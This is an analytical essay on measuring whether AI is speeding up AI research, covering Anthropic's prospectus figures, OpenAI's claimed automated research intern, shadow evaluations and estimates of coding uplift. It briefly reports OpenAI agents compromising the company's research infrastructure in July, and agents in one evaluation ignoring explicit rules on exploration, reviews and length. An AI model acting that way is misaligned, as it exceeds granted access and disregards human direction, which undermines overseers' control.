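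Outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for OpenAI, which has filed for a stock market listing only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). They cannot repeat it for Google DeepMind either, because it belongs to Alphabet, whose accounts cover a far larger business.

### Spending on computing power and on people

The capital share of AI research is spending on computing power divided by total research spending. If AI agents take over work from people, the company pays for computing instead of salaries, so the share should rise. A bigger training run or more expensive chips would also raise it. Higher pay for researchers would lower it, even if automation were spreading.

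In its account of Anthropic's prospectus, Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. Total research spending is harder to isolate. Adding the operating loss given in TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) to the revenue left after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing gives Anthropic's combined spending on research and general overhead.

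| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Left after serving, partner fees and marketing | 0.02 | 10.75 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.69 |
| Research and overhead | 2.12 | 11.44 |
| Computing for research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Capital share, at least | 57% | 52% |

The true shares are probably higher, because the computing figure is a minimum and the total includes overhead, though computing used by staff outside research slightly offsets this. The apparent fall is too small to mean much. According to Tom's Hardware, research spending grew about fivefold, and computing for research grew by about the same factor, so the share probably stayed about the same.

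Share-based pay could easily hide a change of this size. Anthropic also publishes adjusted results, which leave out share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. In the second quarter of 2026, adjusted operating profit was 19% of $11.6 billion in revenue, or about $2.2 billion, while Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* describes the ordinary operating profit as small. The excluded costs were therefore roughly $2 billion that quarter. If all of that belonged to research and overhead, removing it would raise the 2026 minimum from 52% to 63%. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion the following May, so the recorded cost of share-based pay could have risen steeply even if staff did no more work.

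Changes in the price of computing also distort spending as a measure of research effort. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, more than for the whole first half of the year. The company says $5 billion of that went to short-term capacity, which typically costs more per unit, so the bill rose faster than the amount of computing. An outsider needs a price index to estimate research effort from spending, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no existing index that fits, because computing gets cheaper quickly while wages do not.

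The most important missing figure is a breakdown of spending on computing. AI companies use research computing for experiments, final training runs and AI agents that do research work, and only the agents take over work from staff. Anthropic treats computing as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides to divide it. OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments, according to an outside estimate.

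In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended at 2% or at 80%. At 2%, agents would still be a minor use of that computing, while at 80% they would have displaced most of the experiments.

The prospectus is timely. Anthropic published its accounts for the first half of the year about four months after the half ended, and an amendment on 2 November added figures up to 30 September. The public could learn of a large shift from staff to AI agents within months if the company reported the two separately.

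### Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new model matches an old one using a third of the computing power for training, efficiency has tripled. If AI speeds up the search for better methods, efficiency should rise faster.

Outsiders can rarely observe efficiency gains directly. They usually estimate them as the improvement that extra computing power doesn't explain, so any error in their figure for computing power also makes their efficiency estimate wrong.

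Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of the yearly gain. For pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for frontier-scale models, while Ho and colleagues found 3. For the whole process of building a model, two estimates are 3.5 and 10. The highest outside estimates are about 60.

Some of this spread comes from differences in what the researchers measured, but a doubling in the pace of improvement would still be hard to detect within it. Doubling the pace squares the yearly factor, so a factor of 3 becomes 9, which is still below the 10 that a different method gives for the pace before any doubling. The range from 3 to 60 is a 3.7-fold difference in pace, or nearly two doublings.

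Applying the same method before and after the suspected change would remove much of the disagreement, but not the uncertainty about computing power. Suppose the estimate for a new model could be wrong by a factor of two. After six months, efficiency would have grown 1.7-fold at the old pace and threefold at double that pace. These gains differ by a factor of only 1.7, which is smaller than the possible error. After a year, the gains would be threefold and ninefold, and the change would start to stand out. Averaging over several years would reduce the error but make it harder to tell when the pace changed.

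Larger training runs can also make algorithms look better than they are. Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show how:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is computing power. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 100. If the company doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400. An observer who assumes that capability is simply A × T will divide by computing power, get 10 before and 20 after, and announce that algorithms have become twice as good. In fact they haven't changed. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that gains are larger at frontier scale makes a milder version of this mistake likely.

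A developer can also use less computing power by training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably include AI companies that train on Claude's responses. Such a company would appear to have made its algorithms more efficient, even though most of the gain came from a competitor's model.

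Even a real gain from AI may be temporary. Suppose two processes each take half of a training budget, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls to 55% of the original, and further improvements to that process can't bring it below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and expect them because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. For the first few months, an outsider could not distinguish a spurt from a lasting acceleration.

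### Estimating the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test for self-sustaining acceleration that combines these kinds of evidence. The test requires three quantities to multiply to more than 1, but most of the inputs are only partly public.

| Input | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Conflicting estimates, with little data on training since 2024 |
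| Growth in research staff and their share of spending | Total headcount, and an older estimate that salaries were a third of training costs |
| Growth in experimental computing and its share of spending | Growth in the total supply of chips (about 3.3 times a year) and rough shares of computing, but not of spending |
| Growth in computing for AI agents and its share of spending | OpenAI's 100-fold figure, without a level |
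| Response of capability to algorithms | A reasonable estimate from public scores and training data |
| Response of research effort to capability | Staff surveys and a few experiments, none of which measure it directly |

The authors calculate the return on research effort by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1 and a threshold of about 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive. Their rough figure for recent progress is only 9% per point, so they conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration for now but could cross the threshold in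 the near future.

This conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic efficiency. If everything else stays as the authors assume, the threshold moves as follows.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |
| 60 times | 4% |

If the gain were 10 times a year, the 9% figure would be above the threshold, and the same evidence would suggest that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would still not necessarily follow, because bottlenecks can weaken the loop again.

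The 9% is almost certainly too high because it treats the engineers' reported fourfold gain as a gain in total research effort. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by a factor of about 1.6, the cube root of 4. Over the 16 index points, that is about 3% a point, below every threshold in the table. The conclusion therefore looks reasonable, but it depends more on labour's modest share of research effort than on precise knowledge of how fast algorithms improve.

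The growth of research effort is also uncertain. The authors assume that AI agents still take a small share of research spending. If agents had taken 5% of it during the six months in which OpenAI reported 100-fold growth, research effort would have grown faster than the authors assume, and each unit would have yielded less. The threshold would then rise from 15% to about 22%.

Their calibration also leaves out a financial feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue, revenue buys chips, and more chips make better models. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and its computing bill nearly quadrupled. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop, if strong enough, could accelerate progress by itself. Anyone who thinks AI researchers sped up Anthropic's progress in 2026 has to rule out the simpler explanation that the company could afford more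 computing.

The test is also unreliable as an alarm, because dividing one growth rate by the other gives the return on research only while algorithmic efficiency improves at a steady rate. If a feedback loop began, that rate would no longer be steady, and the calculation would stop working just when outsiders needed it.

Another way to estimate how research effort responds to capability doesn't rely on surveys. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents by a number for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the existing one. Estimates from 2023 imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, agents would have to take about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold, while at 0.15 even the entire budget would fall slightly short.

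Half of research spending would be a rough threshold, because the estimates behind it are old and combine studies of different tasks and models. But an auditor could check it from a company's books, without judging how well the AI does research.

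## OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern

An auditor could not check OpenAI's best-known threshold, having an automated research intern, from the company's books alone. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the goal to October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher.

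### A definition without a pass mark

OpenAI defines a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take an experienced person several days. The definition includes no success rate, list of tasks or limit on how much the human may help. On the loosest reading, a system would qualify by completing one three-day task with constant correction, while a strict reading would require it to finish most such tasks with no help after the first instruction.

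The wording also seems to have loosened. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous" research intern for tasks that would take a person a few days. By September, the word "autonomous" was gone, and tasks of a few days were only some of those the intern could do. The change may just be imprecise phrasing, but OpenAI had not published a pass mark in advance, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the original goal or an easier one.

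OpenAI doesn't say which of its measurements showed that it had reached the goal. Its post contains several, nearly all from its own logs. Outsiders learned of the mid-August figures quickly, about three weeks after OpenAI collected them, but most of those figures measure how much researchers use agents rather than what the agents achieve.

### What the activity figures count

OpenAI updated some of these figures on 18 November in a second post.

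| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day |

The first figure is for the median member of OpenAI's research organisation, ranked by use of coding agents. "Researcher" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The dollar amount is what a customer would pay for the same use, so it can rise if a new model costs more or writes more text to solve the same problem.

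*The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper by Johnston, Holtz and other OpenAI staff and contractors, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, in June 2026 as in November 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* gives a 124-fold rise since December for the typical research employee. Nobody at OpenAI claims that research sped up by either factor.

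An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent left on for 24 hours counts as three workdays whether or not it makes progress. eWeek therefore reads the 3.1 figure as the amount of work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. The October figure isn't directly comparable, because Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives it per calendar day. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday, so use grew faster after August than a direct comparison of the two figures would show.

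The number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to research output. In August 2026 it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The company connects this with the spread of Codex, its coding agent, but cautions that its computing power also grew significantly over the period. More computing power would allow more experiments even without an agent.

Another reason for caution is that experiments per experimenter peaked in a month when OpenAI was holding back work on its best model. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. New restrictions on 7 August cut the computing allocated to Astra-class models, its most capable, by a further 59% within a week in the training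 workloads that it analysed. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of that fall. The count gives a minor test on an older model the same weight as an experiment that changes the next model.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens into six phases of research defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind of research activity grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure remained the largest category, technical help and the monitoring of training runs rose markedly, and high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens. A token count probably understates the role of planning, because a decision that redirects a team for months may fit in a paragraph, while the code to carry it out runs to thousands of lines. However, OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities.

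Some of the most persuasive evidence is anecdotal. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal help channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Staff presumably found help elsewhere, and they had no reason to change their habits for the sake of a public report.

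This frees time, but it may not speed up the whole research process by as much. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and that computing power also limits progress. Its measure of output has risen far less than its measures of use. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November post. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. Even if the two versions and periods were comparable, the pace would have risen by only 17%, while agents' running time per researcher rose 11-fold between May and October.

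### Success rates stop short of several days

To support its claim to have an automated research intern, OpenAI needs to show that its agents complete the tasks researchers give them. For its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in past sessions would have taken a human and to classify whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several ranges of task length.

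The classifier saves people from reading thousands of sessions, but an AI judge may miss the same subtle error that the agent missed. The calculation also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose the classifier finds 40 successes, 20 failures and 40 uncertain cases. The published rate would be 67%, while the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. The uncertain cases probably include much of the open-ended work, since it is the hardest to grade.

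Over the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. These tasks still count towards the definition of an intern, because it allows human direction. But the figure counts one short correction the same as an afternoon of supervision, so it is hard to tell how much time the agent saved researchers.

The November post concentrates on the rate of unaided success, which doubled between March and October to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Neither post gives a success rate in its main findings for tasks longer than eight hours, although the definition includes tasks of a few days. OpenAI's September graph of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, so results on several-day tasks would appear there only after many researchers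 had tried them.

Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request for a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. But these requests came from customers, and the figure doesn't show how many the agents fulfilled.

The nearest thing to published evidence on longer work came in July, when OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that this contribution doesn't appear in the 81-page system card, OpenAI's safety and capability document.

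The November figures allow a rough estimate for longer tasks. The table below uses a logistic curve, like METR's, fitted to the two rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges.

| Unaided work, estimated from OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
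| Success on a three-day task (24 working hours) | 3% | 17% |

These numbers are imprecise because each curve has only two points. But unaided success on one three-day task in six would be far from reliable, despite being a large improvement since March. OpenAI could reasonably call such a system an intern if modest human help raised the success rate a lot, but it has not published the figure that would show this.

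The estimates also help make sense of a dispute about OpenAI's data. In September, Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, read the company's chart as showing that agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that take a human less than 15 minutes. He put their 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026, with July close to the average. Based on Epoch AI's index, he would have expected horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. He argues that fully autonomous self-improvement would require agents to string together many research tasks reliably, over work that takes people weeks or months, and that OpenAI's agents are nowhere near that.

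The 80% horizon can hardly move even as the success rate on longer tasks doubles. On METR's benchmarks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, but in the estimates above the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold while the 80% horizon grew by about a quarter. One possible reason is that some short tasks fail because the request was ambiguous or a tool broke, which a better model may not fix. But Naam's November figure of 16 minutes already allows for such failures. He notes that OpenAI had changed its method since September, so outsiders should not combine the two posts' results into one trend. Both months in the table come from the November post, so the change does not affect that comparison.

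Naam's reading is strong evidence against OpenAI having a reliable autonomous researcher. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI having an automated research intern, since nobody expects interns to succeed 80% of the time without help. Researchers may also have delegated harder tasks over time, which would hold the success rate down even as the agents improved.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could also make the agents look better than they are. In the November post, OpenAI gives unaided success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run and serve models. The Russian report adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. If researchers gave agents only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the total, overall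 success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

Use grew notably between January and August for monitoring and technical help, the two types of task with the highest success rates. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain. To separate this effect from better performance on the same kinds of task, an outsider would need success rates for March and October by both type and length of task.

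### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

In the November post, OpenAI also reported asking 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In a separate question about their team's computing power, the median was 30%.

The first answer implies an uplift of about 1.67 times, because six people with agents would get as much done as ten without them. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported would justify giving up three-quarters of the team. The comparison is loose, because it assumes that output rises in proportion to staff and that people can imagine working without agents. But people may answer more soberly when asked about giving up colleagues than when asked how much more productive they feel.

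The same answer is also relevant to the threshold that Clymer and colleagues proposed, at which losing its AI agents would hurt a company more than losing half its technical staff. OpenAI's median of 40% is just short of half, but the answers are respondents' opinions about their own teams over three months, not a measurement of the whole company. The full distribution of answers would be more useful than the median, since a team that relies on agents for nearly everything may already be past the threshold.

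In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having the help of a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae. This supports calling the model an "intern" more directly than token counts do, at least for the assistance these researchers want. But a model is available at any hour and can work on several problems at once, so the preference doesn't show that its judgement matches the engineer's.

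OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November post, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

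Outsiders cannot check this division of credit, and even the participants may struggle to say who came up with an idea during a conversation. But the reports describe a qualitative change within a few months, in an area where token counts showed very little. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that the agents lacked "research taste" and produced work that needed close checking before anyone tried it at scale.

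### A test that outsiders can run

Kirgis and colleagues devised a way to test research judgement without a company's logs. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the people who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have seen the findings in training and cannot look them up, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

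They ran the test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for AI chips, its own computer and web access. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs, with the open agent software OpenClaw.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for one paper's originality. The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled, and thought the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

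The logs show that the agents proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but rejected them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. As instructed, they got AI reviews of their drafts. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both runs ended with hours left and less than half of the model budget spent, although none of the AI reviews had recommended acceptance.

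Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software. Nearly all the same failures recurred, so a poor choice of agent software probably doesn't explain them.

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases could matter in a close case, but neither paper came close to acceptance. The team released the reviews, along with the agent's work for the paper whose original is now public, so other experts can judge for themselves.

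The test was also harder than the work OpenAI's definition describes. It gave agents an open-ended question and no supervisor, whereas an intern gets a well-defined task and direction. Few human interns would produce a NeurIPS paper alone in six days. The agents' unaided engineering therefore somewhat supports OpenAI's claim, over a period as long as the definition requires. But the agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. This counts against the claim even by OpenAI's own definition, because a system that works "under human direction" has to follow that direction.

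Outsiders could test the claim more closely by giving the agents self-contained tasks of two or three days from unpublished projects, with a fixed number of human interventions, and giving the same tasks to human interns. Anyone could then see how much supervision the agents needed and whether the agents did better than the interns.

Shadow evaluations suit OpenAI's next goal better. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). This goal has no published pass mark either. Heaven reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center", which is no easier to assess.

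Conference acceptance would be a poor substitute. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

A company could instead commit in advance to a shadow evaluation of, say, 20 unpublished papers chosen by outsiders, and claim success only if the original authors accepted at least ten of the agents' versions. An agent with a one-in-five chance of acceptance on each paper would pass by luck about once in 400 attempts. At the budget Kirgis and colleagues used, the model credit would cost $60,000, and AI chips would be extra. Experts' time would be harder to find, since each review takes days. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay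 by members of the same team, reports that analyzing the logs from just two papers took them over a hundred hours. Outsiders could run such a test as soon as a model was public, but they would need OpenAI's cooperation to test one it used only internally.

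## Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude does

Anthropic has published figures that suit a threshold based on AI's share of the work, whereas OpenAI claimed that an AI system had filled a role. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gave the first figures, which covered code, staff productivity and research judgement. In September Anthropic added an index of how far Claude had automated the company's AI research as a whole. The September figures described work done in August, so outsiders did not have to wait long for them, but every number came from Anthropic's own records and staff.

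### What the June figures count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude. It thinks the true share is higher, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from ordinary software that generates code automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

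Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the same post gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which is not equivalent because output had already begun to rise in 2025. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

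Together, the two figures suggest that Claude writes more than 80% of the code. If each engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Engineers who leave most of their coding to Claude are unlikely to be writing more code themselves than before, so much of that 20% probably comes from Claude or automatic tools.

The share also becomes harder to interpret as it approaches 100%. If people kept writing the same amount of code, a rise from 80% to 90% would mean the total had doubled. If they wrote half as much, the same rise would mean the total had not changed. A company could therefore cross a 95% threshold either by producing more code in total or by having people write less of it.

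Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. From real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

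A model could score well here without having better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. The company acknowledges this and uses the researcher's choice as a baseline for comparing models. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that rate holds for Mythos Preview, the model would win more than half of all moments only if the researcher's choice had room for improvement in over two-thirds of them.

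A score of 50% is therefore a poor threshold, since Anthropic could move a model's score above or below it by changing the mix of moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were scored on the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so each score has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

Claude has done better on research when people set a clear target. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. That is about ten times the researchers' hours, if they worked 40-hour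 weeks. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score, and they did far worse.

### From more code to faster research

None of these figures shows how much faster Anthropic's research goes. Amdahl's law gives a first estimate. If coding takes a share c of a project's time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

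1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If coding takes up half of research time and becomes eight times as fast, research overall becomes 1.78 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only double the speed. If coding takes up 30% of the time, the overall speedup is 1.36 times and cannot exceed 1.43 times. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code.

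This calculation assumes that researchers code eight times as fast, but Anthropic reported eight times as much code. If every project needed the same amount of code as before, researchers who coded eight times as fast would finish 1.78 times as many projects and merge only 1.78 times as much code. An eightfold rise in code means that they are also putting far more code into each project. How much faster the research goes depends on how useful that extra code is.

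Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that it is worth a lot. He assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done, so they would not bother with the extra code unless it helped. He starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or 2.83. He calls this "serial" uplift, meaning that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything 2.83 times as fast.

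| Share of time on coding before AI | Coding eight times as fast, same code per project | Instantaneous coding, same code per project | Eight times as much code, Kwa's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.36 | 1.43 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 70% | 2.58 | 3.33 | 4.29 |

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa tests how much the result depends on this assumption by varying the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace the other. The elasticity is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula. At 0.5, eightfold output would require researchers to code 23 times as fast while spending 17% of their time on it, and uplift would be 2.75. At 2, they would code 4.8 times as fast and spend 83% of their time on it, and uplift would be 2.91.

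The answer barely changes because two effects offset each other. If extra code is not worth much, researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If extra code is very valuable, a smaller increase in speed would explain the output. The results agree so closely partly by luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when output has risen about 7.4-fold. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing the share of time its researchers now spend on coding.

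Kwa then drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. If it helps less with high-stakes code, he gets an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. His central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, those who had AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Kwa tries dividing by 1.83, which reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, to 8 times in the spring.

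Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have built by hand. Some of his colleagues there disagree with his conclusion. One replied that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6.

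Others objected that much of the new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code. That code can be worth writing because it wins customers, even if it does nothing for research. This is a serious problem for Kwa's argument, because he infers the research value of code from the time staff choose to spend on it, and the eightfold figure covers everyone who contributes code. Kwa acknowledges a similar problem when he notes that people may write more code because it has become more fun.

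Outsiders can't settle this without Anthropic's codebase, but someone with access could make a start with fairly little effort. One suggestion is to sample human and AI code, have a model delete as many lines as it can without changing what the code does, and compare how much is left. A sample sorted into research and product code would help even more. The uplift in Kwa's formula would fall to 2 if the real increase in useful research code were fourfold. The increase could easily be that low once wordiness, low-value tools and product code are excluded.

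The pace of progress depends on computing power as well as researcher uplift. Kwa cites a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt that multiplies the pace by uplift raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83 would make progress 1.77 times as fast, and the sceptical figure of 1.6 would make it 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's pace of progress, its formal threshold for acceleration.

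### How far to trust staff estimates

Asking researchers how much more they get done avoids guessing what a line of code is worth. In a March 2026 poll, 130 employees across Anthropic's research teams compared their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI model. The median answer was a fourfold uplift.

Anthropic asked only about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway. This was sensible, because AI also leads people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. Counting that as four years of extra output would be misleading if Anthropic would not have fixed the errors without Claude.

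But people are bad at judging their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, which randomized whether developers could use AI on each task, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of roughly 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made an error of the same size, their actual uplift would be about 2.7-fold rather than fourfold.

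However, there is no good reason to expect the same error from Anthropic's staff. The developers' mistake came partly from inexperience with AI tools, and Anthropic's staff are hardly inexperienced. But they have to compare their work with a way of working that some of them have given up; one employee had not personally written any code for about five months. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below fourfold, and cites METR's research as one reason.

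METR tried to repeat its trial with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these models do speed developers up materially, but that the method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks from the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to do it unaided. AI probably helped less on the remaining tasks, so the true speed-up was likely larger than the raw data suggested.

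Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes time per task a misleading measure of productivity. A developer who used to finish a task in two hours might now supervise three agents that each take three hours. Each task takes 50% longer, but the developer finishes three in three hours, twice the old rate.

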